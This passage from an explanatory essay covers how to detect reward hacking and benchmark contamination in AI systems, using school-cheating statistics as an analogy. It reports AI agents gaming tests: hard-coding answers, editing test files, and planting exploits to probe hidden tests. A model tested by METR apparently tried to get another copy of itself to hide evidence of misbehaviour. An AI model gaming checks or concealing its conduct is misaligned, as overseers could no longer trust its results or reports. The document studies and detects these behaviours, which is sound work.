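Divergence from the reference policy is useful for detection because a developer can estimate it without measuring the true objective. If an agent makes a large gain in proxy reward and behaves very unusually, the developer has good reason to watch it play. This combination isn't evidence of gaming by itself, because an agent that discovers a faster racing line also behaves unlike the reference policy. Genuine specialisation causes the same confusion with schools.

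Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the divergence during training, which keeps the agent near ordinary behaviour. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. They report better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method across five environments, which is partly to be expected because their method optimises the worst case directly.

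The definition depends awkwardly on the reference policy. A beginner who steers at random never finishes a boat race either. If that beginner is the reference policy and finishing is the true objective, the circling agent does no worse, so by this definition it hasn't hacked its reward. Wahi's example also falls outside the definition, since defect identification got no worse. Both cases still count as gaming in the broader sense used for schools.

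### Automatic detectors

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to automate the comparison of proxy and true reward. They ran five training algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes (single attempts at a game or task) and classed 21.3 percent as reward hacking. That is far higher than the rate of cheating in Chicago's classes, but Shihab and colleagues had built three of the environments to provoke hacking.

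They used six detectors, three of which closely resemble the methods for schools.

The ratio test divides proxy reward by true reward. It takes the median ratio from normal episodes as a baseline and calculates the current ratio over a sliding window of a tenth of the episode, with a minimum of 10 steps. It flags the episode if the two diverge by more than 0.3. How the test compares them is unclear, because the paper uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, but gives the baseline as a single number.

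Ratios also depend on where a scale starts. An episode with a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of 4 has a ratio of 3. Subtracting 3 from every true reward leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged but raises this ratio to 12. Standardised scores are unaffected by such shifts.

The falling-correlation test calculates the correlation between proxy and true reward over the last 50 steps. It compares this with the correlation expected from early training and flags a drop of more than 0.5. If the 50 steps were independent, chance would rarely cause so large a drop from a high starting value. But neighbouring steps in a game are usually similar, so 50 of them contain less information than 50 separate games.

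A well-trained agent can also trigger this test without gaming the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, and their correlation is 0.90 early on, when performance varies widely. If the agent later plays so consistently that the standard deviation of its true reward falls to a fifth of its earlier value, while the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.38. That drop of 0.52 is large enough for a flag.

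The outlier test flags a score as implausible in itself if it is far outside the range covered by the middle half of scores, by more than three times the width of that range in either direction. For a normal distribution, the upper limit is 4.7 standard deviations above average, which about 1 score in 850,000 would exceed. The test doesn't need the true objective, but it also doesn't use a companion metric, so it can't distinguish an exploit from a brilliant result. If proxy scores have heavy tails, it will also flag many more honest episodes.

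The other three detectors look for strange statistics in the reward signal, unusual sequences of actions, and interference with the code that calculates the reward. A weighted vote combines all six.

The table gives precision, the share of flagged episodes that involved hacking, and recall, the share of hacking episodes that were flagged. The last column can be calculated from precision and recall, assuming that 21.3 percent of the tested episodes involved hacking.

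| Method | Precision | Recall | Normal episodes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple ratio threshold | 0.42 | 0.65 | 24% |
| All six detectors | 0.78 | 0.82 | 6% |
| All except the ratio test | 0.72 | 0.80 | 8% |
| All except the falling-correlation test | 0.73 | 0.79 | 8% |
| All except the outlier test | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |

A simple threshold on the ratio is a weak sign of hacking, because more than half of its flags were false even with hacking this common. The two tests that use the true objective contributed more to the combined result than the outlier test did, but removing either one made only a modest difference.

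Precision would be lower in a setting where hacking is rare. If only 1 percent of episodes involved hacking and the error rates stayed the same, about 12 percent of the full set's flags would be correct, compared with about 3 percent of the simple threshold's flags.

All these numbers may be unreliable. One passage describes the 2,156 labelled episodes as non-hacking, although a fifth were supposedly hacking. Shihab and colleagues also gave a standard classifier the expert labels and features from their own detectors, and it did surprisingly worse than methods that had no labels.

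Shihab and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new abstract's main idea is now the Evaluator Stress Test, which changes something that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting, and checks whether the score moves. A score that rises with formatting while the content stays the same suggests gaming. This is a kind of retest, and it applies to language models as well as game-playing agents. Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent on 1,200 labelled language-model examples.

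The new abstract gives a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent for the 2,156 reinforcement-learning episodes. The earlier version reported the same figures for its six detectors. These figures are best read as the authors' own claims until another group reproduces them.

Even if the figures are right, the ratio and correlation tests require the true reward, which developers often can't measure. If they could measure it easily at every step, they would usually train on it. Shihab and colleagues had five specialists propose true objectives and debate them over three rounds until at least 80 percent agreed. They acknowledge that their method has limited use when people dispute the objective.

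In one simulated application, a robot controller gained 78 percent in speed and lost 43 percent in precision. Those scores alone don't show whether it gamed a reward for speed. It did if its designers wanted precise work, but not if they wanted fast work and would accept some errors.

A developer who can't measure the true objective everywhere can still have people judge a sample, but the sample needs to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers approve 70 of 100 answers from an early version of a model and 60 of 100 from a later one. The 10-percentage-point difference has a sampling error of nearly 7 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400 answers from each version, the sampling error would be about 3 points.

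### Planting a known bias

For open-ended writing, developers often use another language model as a judge to score each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. If the judge overrates flattery or a particular layout, the model being trained can learn to use it to raise its score. Developers usually have no exact measure of quality to compare with the judge's score.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the weakness themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric in the ordinary way, and a second checks only for a planted feature. The training reward is

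$$\text{clean score} + 0.5 \times b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a rigid layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time.

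To date the onset of hacking, they tracked the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the planted feature. They smoothed both and found the first step at which both had passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

This onset shows when the shortcut became common, which isn't necessarily when quality began to fall. The bonus is always either 0.5 or zero, so the gap is half the share of answers in which the second judge detected the feature. The two series therefore measure nearly the same thing, and neither requires the clean score to drop. Wang and colleagues describe the onset as a working reference, not absolute truth.

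The odds ratio in the table compares how often successful and unsuccessful answers had the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column gives the best detector's estimate of the onset.

| Planted feature and task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range | Detector's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
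| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| Layout, instructions | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| Words, health | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| Blessings, health | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| Words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |

Features that correlated with good answers, or at least not with bad ones, took over much sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced these features along with the skills that made the answers good. The finding is tentative because there were only six runs, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on early correlations, since the first shortcuts a model finds may occur in good answers and so look harmless at the start.

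The best detector was a language-model agent that Wang and colleagues built for the purpose. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compared answers from early and late in the run, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared and then narrowed down the step at which its use rose sharply. Its errors totaled 120 steps across the six runs, mostly from the layout run, where hacking developed so gradually that the range covers 142 steps.

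General-purpose coding agents had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six runs, and giving them the scores did not make their estimates more accurate. The detector's advantage came from comparing answers over time. But the comparison excludes the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

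Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models on separate benchmarks, which could serve as companion metrics. The table covers the models trained on instructions. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Training reward | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
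| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The problem shows up on IFBench, where all three models trained with a bonus scored below the original. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising model scored highest of the five. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's habits happened to suit the Arena-Hard judge. A companion metric that relies on a similar judge may therefore be vulnerable to the same exploit.

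In the health runs, the choice of comparison changes which models look worse. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and training on the clean score raised this to 47.4. The models trained with bonuses for words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, and the self-praising model scored 36.1. If HealthBench is the true objective and the original model is the reference policy, only the self-praising model meets Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking. The other two had learned the shortcut but still improved slightly on the original. All three scored lower than the model trained on the clean score.

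### Reading what the agent did

In programming tasks, developers can compare the gap directly with what they find by reading the agent's work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. An agent could hard-code the answers to the visible tests or edit the test files. Hidden tests served as a companion metric, because a program with hard-coded answers passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones.

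A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective at identifying clear cases of hacking, and the hidden tests added very little. One likely reason is that honest attempts with bugs can also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones. They can produce the same gap between visible and hidden test scores as hacking does, even though the code looks quite different.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced a harder version of the problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test includes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

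METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

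| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks, which may be too harsh, since a model can cheat on a problem it could solve. Counting cheating as success treats an answer obtained by cheating as evidence of skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

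The 270-hour figure is extreme, but the model's related scores are ordinary. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI that the model was not significantly better than the best existing systems at software and research tasks. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour estimate is about level with the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below the one for its Claude Mythos.

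A gap like this would have been a good reason to investigate, but it could not have shown what had happened. The model might have cheated or been unusually good at METR's tasks, or the estimate might have failed because no task in the set takes a person anywhere near 270 hours. METR knew that cheating was involved because it had examined individual runs. The companion metrics then helped in judging how capable the model really was, which the runs could not show.

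The other benchmark scores weren't ideal for that purpose because they came from OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Reading the runs works only if the cheating is visible in them. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. But in some of the incidents OpenAI had shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

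## Applying the test to language-model benchmark scores

METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, but most people who compare language models have only published scores. Because companies rarely disclose their training data, outsiders usually can't look up whether it contains a benchmark's questions, so they have to rely more on comparing scores.

The comparison works only if benchmark scores predict each other, and mostly they do. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) analysed the scores of 5,452 models in the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Two principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores, accounted for 90 percent of the variation. For 118 models on 114 more varied benchmarks, eight components were needed to account for the same share.

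If companion benchmarks explained 90 percent of the variance in a target score, ungamed scores would scatter around their expected values by 0.32 standard deviations, about half the figure in the school examples. That is optimistic for recent models, because too few of them have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. One of Smola's tables, for example, covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but two-thirds of the scores are missing.

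### How ConStat works

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns the comparison into a statistical test. It defines contamination as a benchmark score higher than the model's performance on similar questions would predict. This definition is broader than the usual one, which is training on the test questions. A developer can also get such a score by making a thousand versions of a model and publishing the one that does best on the benchmark.

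The test has five steps:

1. Choose the reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 from companies such as Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Choose a reference benchmark, which serves as the companion metric.
3. Fit a curve that converts scores on the reference benchmark into scores on the target benchmark.
4. Read the suspected model's expected score off the curve and subtract it from the actual score.
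5. Estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

In the paper's example, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected 37 percent on the target benchmark, which is harder. The model actually scores 72 percent there, 35 points above the expected score. Subtracting one raw score from the other would have understated the gap as 12 points.

The curve comes from matching places in two rankings. The table shows how this works with five invented reference models.

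| Place | Score on the reference benchmark | Score on the target benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 65 | 42 |
| 3 | 55 | 31 |
| 4 | 45 | 28 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 |

Each column is sorted separately, so the two scores in a row may belong to different models. A model that scores 60 on the reference benchmark falls halfway between second and third place, so its expected target score is halfway between 42 and 31, or about 37. ConStat draws a smooth curve through the points instead of joining them with straight lines.

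If both sets of scores are normally distributed, matching ranks means that a model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark should be two above average on the other. ConStat is therefore a nonlinear version of Payne and Jones's simple difference. For the same reason as that difference, it flags too few models with very high companion scores and too many with very low ones. These errors shrink as the correlation between the benchmarks approaches 1.

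The last step in ConStat is bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the reference models and questions with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curve and recalculates the gap. After many repetitions, the spread of the gaps shows how much the estimate depends on which models and questions happened to be in the study. In the example, the p-value is 0.01 percent.

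The resampling behind that p-value measures error in the curve and in the scores, but leaves out the ordinary scatter of honest models around the curve. Suppose that scatter is 4 points and the error is 1.5 points. A model 3 points above the curve would have a p-value of about 2 percent, although more than a fifth of honest models lie at least that far above it. A small p-value therefore shows that the gap is real, but not that it would be rare in an honest model. An investigator can partly correct for this by testing whether the gap exceeds, say, 10 points instead of zero.

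### Reworded questions, new questions and other benchmarks

How much honest scatter there is depends on the reference benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues use three kinds.

| Reference benchmark | What a gap suggests | Honest reasons for a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same questions, reworded | The model memorised the exact wording | Few, since the skill is the same |
| New questions of the same kind | The model learned those particular questions | The new questions may differ from the old in some unnoticed way |
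| Another benchmark for the same skill | The model's advantage is limited to one benchmark | Different topics or formats, or genuine specialisation |

When a model scores much higher on a benchmark than on reworded versions of the same questions, the gap is hard to explain without gaming. A child who can work out the price of six apples can also work out the price of six pears, and models whose scores aren't gamed should scatter very little around the curve relating the two scores. Comparing scores on two different benchmarks has all the difficulties of comparing the Texas state test with NAEP, so Dekoninck and colleagues treat a gap there as by far the least serious kind.

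Microsoft's Phi-2, a small model, scored 59 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That was 36 points more than its score on another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, predicted, with a p-value below 0.01 percent. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires it to choose an answer immediately. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Microsoft's focus on reasoning in training helped only where the model had room to reason. They found no significant gap between Phi-2's scores on the original GSM8K questions and on reworded or new ones, which fits that explanation.

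New questions are the most useful compromise, but someone has to write them. Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write about 1,000 for each benchmark. Questions are probably easier for the model that wrote them than for other models, so these can't fairly test GPT-4 Turbo. Wrong answer keys matter less, because they lower every model's score and the curve allows for that.

### Models with known contamination

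To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 70 copies of two small models on benchmark questions and discarded nine whose training had gone wrong. That left 61 copies, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded versions.

ConStat detected 89 percent of the 46 models that had trained on the original questions when it used reworded questions as the reference. When it used new questions, it detected 98 percent of all 61 models, missing one. The best of the older methods, which look for signs of the questions in a model's word probabilities or outputs, detected 85 and 71 percent, respectively. The older methods also needed questions known to be clean to set their thresholds, and an outside investigator rarely has such questions.

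Reworded questions were a worse reference than new questions because training on leaked questions also helps a model answer the same questions in other words. For the GSM8K models that ConStat caught with reworded questions, using new questions instead made the estimated inflation 2.3 times as large on average. The GSM8K models it missed with reworded questions had trained on reworded data or had gone through the questions only once. Dekoninck and colleagues consider these cases more likely in practice, so an investigator who relies on rewording alone may miss the most common kind of contamination.

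They had trained each model on only half of a benchmark, so they could also check the estimated size of the inflation by comparing the model's scores on the two halves. The estimates accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the true effects. Where the estimates were clearly too high, the model had a perfect score on the leaked half, so the true effect could not have been any larger.

These detection rates cover only contaminated models, so they don't show how often the method raises false alarms. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), a later study of the same data, examined models that had been trained on a benchmark's official training questions but not its test questions, which is legitimate. Its method, which also compares original with reworded questions, flagged none of them. But there were only two such models,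 and a method that wrongly flagged half of all uncontaminated models would still flag neither a quarter of the time.

### What ConStat found in 2024

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested each reference model, leaving it out of the reference group for its own test. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant gaps against reworded questions and four against new ones. In the table, ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage.

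| Model | Benchmark | Score | Points above expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | GSM8K | 39.0 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-70b | ARC-Challenge | 69.0 | 6.6 |
| Llama-2-Instruct-70b | HellaSwag | 85.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.7 | 3.1 |

The excess made up about a fifth of Mistral's GSM8K score. Only the Llama 2 result has independent support, because Meta reported contamination on HellaSwag. The gap is the main evidence for the other three.

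Among models outside the reference group, Yi-34b had an excess of about 6 points on both ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. In May 2024, the three best small models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, scored about 9 points too high on GSM8K. This could have happened without their makers training on the test. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and people often built new ones by merging old ones and keeping the combination with the best benchmark scores. The top models on such a list will have inflated scores because selecting the highest scores favors lucky results, which is also why the top school in a ranking has usually been lucky.

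All these models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They also show that models from respected companies can make a flawed reference group. Contaminated models in the group make other contaminated models look more normal, just as dishonest schools do in a reference group of schools. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral-7b-v0.1 from the group for this reason but kept the two Llama models, preferring to miss some contaminated models rather than wrongly flag more uncontaminated ones.

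### Looking at single questions

ConStat compares totals, so it can't show which questions a model answered suspiciously well. Jacob and Levitt solved the same problem in Chicago by estimating how likely each pupil was to give each answer. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for language models.

They give each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$, and each question $q$ a difficulty $b_q$ and a sharpness $a_q$, which measures how abruptly the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

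$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_q(\theta_i - b_q)}}.$$

With $y$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standardised surprise is

$$\frac{y - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

On a question with difficulty 3 and sharpness 1, a model with ability 3 has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and a correct answer gives a surprise of 1. A model with ability 0 has a 4.7 percent chance, and a correct answer gives a surprise of 4.5.

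A surprise of 4.5 on one question isn't extraordinary, though a standardised gap of that size between two school averages would be. By construction, such a surprise happens about once in 21 attempts, so a weak model that tries 300 such questions should get about 14 right. Sixty correct answers would be suspicious, as would a cluster of correct answers among questions that had appeared online.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 18 leading models, using coding, mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks. They planted false successes by changing between 0.5 and 5 percent of all results from wrong to right, choosing questions that weak models had failed and few other models could solve. They then ranked every result by how surprising it was. When they estimated model abilities and question difficulties from the original results, a planted success ranked above a randomly chosen honest result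 more than 99.5 percent of the time.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues planted successes where they were least likely, whereas real contamination also affects questions that a model might have answered correctly anyway. Real cases may also be rare. The coding benchmarks produced 5,400 results, so a rate of 0.5 percent means 27 planted ones. A threshold that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag about 24 planted results and 54 others.

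Detection was weaker when Li and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from the altered results, because each false success makes a model look more able, which makes the next false success less surprising. This is a good reason for benchmark owners to keep old, trusted results.

They also ran a version for open-ended answers, where another model scores each response's quality. In that version, planted increases ranked above honest results 93 to 98 percent of the time.

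DualEval has more trouble with specialisation because it gives each model only one ability score for a whole field. Its coding questions include both short programming exercises and long tasks at a computer terminal. A model unusually good at terminal work, perhaps for the reasons behind Epoch AI's "Claudiness", will produce a run of surprising successes even if no questions leaked. Li and colleagues suggest using several ability scores for each model in future versions.

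### Inflated scores in the same order

Many people read a leaderboard only to learn which model is better. If contamination raised every score by 5 points, the order would still be right. Xiao and Cheng examined whether contamination changes the order, using the answers that Dekoninck and colleagues had released for 47 public models on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU.

The models' ranking on the original questions had a correlation of 0.997 with their ranking on reworded ones, and no model moved more than three places. With new questions instead of reworded ones, the correlation was 0.972. In a simulation, contamination had to favour half of the models by about 16 percentage points before the order changed much.

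The method could detect larger effects. When Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, one fell 17 places on the reworded questions and another fell 10.

A correlation of 0.997 is less reassuring at the top of a leaderboard, and it is little help in choosing between the two best models. If neighbouring models in a list of 47 swapped places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation would still be 0.997. It is so high partly because the list runs from very weak models to strong ones, and no plausible amount of contamination would lift the very weak models above the strong ones.

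Xiao and Cheng also looked for individual models that had gained more than others. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed an excess against both reworded and new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues emphasised none of these three, even though both studies used the same answers. This is probably mainly because Xiao and Cheng required an excess in both comparisons, while those 2024 cases that Dekoninck and colleagues did emphasise showed a significant gap only against new questions.

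The largest of the three excesses, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's on GSM8K, was 16 points against reworded questions but only 6 against new ones. Leaked questions should produce a larger excess against new questions than against reworded ones, because a model that has memorised a question usually keeps some of its advantage when the wording changes. Something peculiar to the reworded set may explain part of the 16 points.

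Rewording a test can lower a model's score even if the model has not memorised the original. On HellaSwag, models that nobody had contaminated scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version, a fall as large as the one for deliberately contaminated models. HellaSwag's wrong endings are written to be tempting, and rewording had made the task harder for every model. An investigator who looked at only one model would probably have concluded from the drop that it had memorised the test.

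### Altered coding tasks

The same problem affects MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026. It changes familiar programming tasks slightly, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests to match. A model with the general skill should pass the updated tests, but one that has learned only the original tasks may reproduce the old solution.

The tasks come from DeepSWE, a benchmark by the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long software-engineering tasks written from scratch, which limits contamination. That protection may not last once developers have had time to train on the tasks or on imitations of them.

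Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, repeated the comparison in November with two recent models and 89 tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Qin and colleagues ran each original task four times and each altered one twice. This gives each drop a sampling error of 4 to 7 points, depending on how similar the repeated attempts at a task are. But the 2.5-point difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

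Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark, learning its particular tasks at the expense of general skill. This is plausible, since a good programmer should have no trouble following a rule about filenames. Another possibility is that the altered tasks are harder. Each new requirement adds a chance of error, and the HellaSwag result shows that a seemingly neutral change can lower clean models' scores by 21 points. Both explanations predict similar drops for the two suspected models, so those drops don't show which one is right.

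The comparison needs reference models that can't have trained on DeepSWE, such as models finished before it came out. If these models fell from 50 to 38 percent, their odds of success would have dropped from 1 to 0.61. The same proportional drop in odds would take DeepSeek's model to about 66 percent and Kimi's to 76. DeepSeek's shortfall would then be only 3 points, well within sampling error, and Kimi's would be 8 points, suggestive at most. If the older models fell by only 1 or 2 points, nearly all of the drop in DeepSeek's and Kimi's scores would need another explanation.

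Even then, the explanation might be habit rather than cheating, as when a programmer who has used one naming convention for years forgets a new rule. Looking at how a model fails can help distinguish the two. In a study by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, which Qin and colleagues repeated, Kimi K3.1 sometimes wrote that its instructions contained rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench. It kept applying such a rule even after the researchers changed the task to contradict it.

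The older Kimi K3 was a natural reference model here. In the repetition, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in the newer model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older one. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 time in 100.

Some of the nine may be good guesses. In one example from the same study, the model listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test used to check a piece of choral music, but any harmony textbook gives similar ranges. Guessing is a much weaker explanation when a model sticks to an old rule that contradicts the written instructions. The evidence is stronger still when a model writes out test questions that appear nowhere in its prompt, as Qin and colleagues found with Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base.

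### Llama 4 Maverick

One well-known dispute about a language model's score did not involve leaked test questions. Visitors to the website LMArena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model second on the leaderboard.

Its other results were less impressive. Meta's table showed it roughly level with DeepSeek V3 on academic benchmarks. On Aider's coding benchmark it solved about 16 percent of the tasks, compared with about 55 percent for V3.

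That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because people's votes and correct answers are only moderately related. An honest model can have a pleasant manner and ordinary coding skills. Li and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that runs LMArena, ranked 18 models by correct answers and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.76 with the matching LMArena rankings. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above average on LMArena and 0.5 above average on other benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.7, its expected score on the other benchmarks is 1.4 standard deviations above average, and about 1 in 10 honest models with that LMArena score would score 0.5 or lower.

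Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the LMArena score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The comparison that mattered was between that model and the one people could download, which had almost the same name. When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised for human preference.

Whether this was gaming depends on what the score was supposed to measure. The rating was an accurate record of votes, since visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers. Some of those votes probably went to style, because the model dropped from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. But the rating was badly wrong as a guide to the model Meta had released. The gap between Maverick's rating and its benchmark scores could not have shown this, because it would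 have looked much the same if Meta had released a model whose answers visitors liked but which was mediocre at programming.

### Two scores for the same model

A gap can also appear when the measuring setup changes but the model doesn't. ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of interactive puzzles that a model has to explore to work out the rules. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

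The scores differed because of the harness, the software that presents a task to a model and manages its memory and tools. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it works. A long puzzle produces more information than a model can easily keep track of, so what the harness keeps or discards can greatly affect the score.

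In the earlier breakdown of a score, these 37 points belong to $M$, the part that comes from the measurement method. They don't show that OpenAI gamed the benchmark, because its customers may use a model with good memory management. But they would distort a comparison with other models. If an investigator fitted a curve to scores from the standard harness and then entered 99.9 percent for Astra, Astra's gap from the curve would be 37 points too large.

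This mistake is easy to make because companies often publish scores without describing the setup. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that recent results for coding agents come with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools. He notes that the published scores would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6, but he doubts that such scores are comparable. An investigator who finds a surprising gap between two published scores should therefore run both models in the same harness before looking for leaked questions.

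## When the companion measures are inflated too

An exploit that also raises the companion scores can hide the gap it would otherwise create.

### What it takes to close the gap

At a correlation of 0.8, the school with 3 in mathematics and 0.5 in English had a standardised gap of 4.33. Suppose officials flag any school with a standardised gap above 2. To avoid a flag with the same mathematics score, the school would need an English score $y$ such that

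$$\frac{3 - 0.8y}{0.6} \le 2, \quad \text{which means} \quad y \ge 2.25.$$

That is 1.75 standard deviations more than it has. The exact correlation matters little here, because the school would need an English score between 2.2 and 2.5 for any correlation between 0.5 and 0.95.

With more companion measures, inflating only one of them backfires. Suppose officials also use science, with the same correlations, and the science score stays at 0.5. The English score would then have to reach 3.8 to bring the combined gap down to 2. But that is 5.7 spreads above the English score predicted from the science score, so officials would have a new reason to look at the school.

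This leads to an argument that evading the test takes as much work as real improvement. The obvious way for a school to raise its scores in mathematics, English, science and anything else officials might check is to teach better, and scores raised that way would be accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues claim that ConStat resists evasion for much the same reason.

The argument depends on how much work it takes to inflate each extra score. Suppose an exploit takes $K$ hours to set up and $k$ hours for each score it inflates, so that inflating $n$ scores takes $K + nk$ hours. If $k$ is about the time needed to raise a score honestly, inflating the companion scores to avoid detection saves little work. But $k$ can be tiny. If someone needs ten hours to get hold of a school's answer sheets and two hours to correct the answers in one subject, inflating one subject takes 12 hours and inflating five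 takes 20, both far less than a year of good teaching.

A gamer can also avoid a flag by inflating the target score less and leaving the companion scores alone. With 0.5 in English, the school has an expected mathematics score of 0.4 and can report up to 1.6 without being flagged. That would still move it from the top third of the state to about the top 5 percent, but the test limits the false gain to 1.2 standard deviations instead of 2.6.

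Companion scores often rise without anyone trying to evade a comparison. A teacher might correct English answer sheets to make the mathematics scores look plausible, or might correct both because both count towards a bonus. The gap between the two scores is equally small in either case. Keeping the choice of companions secret can help against deliberate evasion, but not against inflation that spreads for other reasons.

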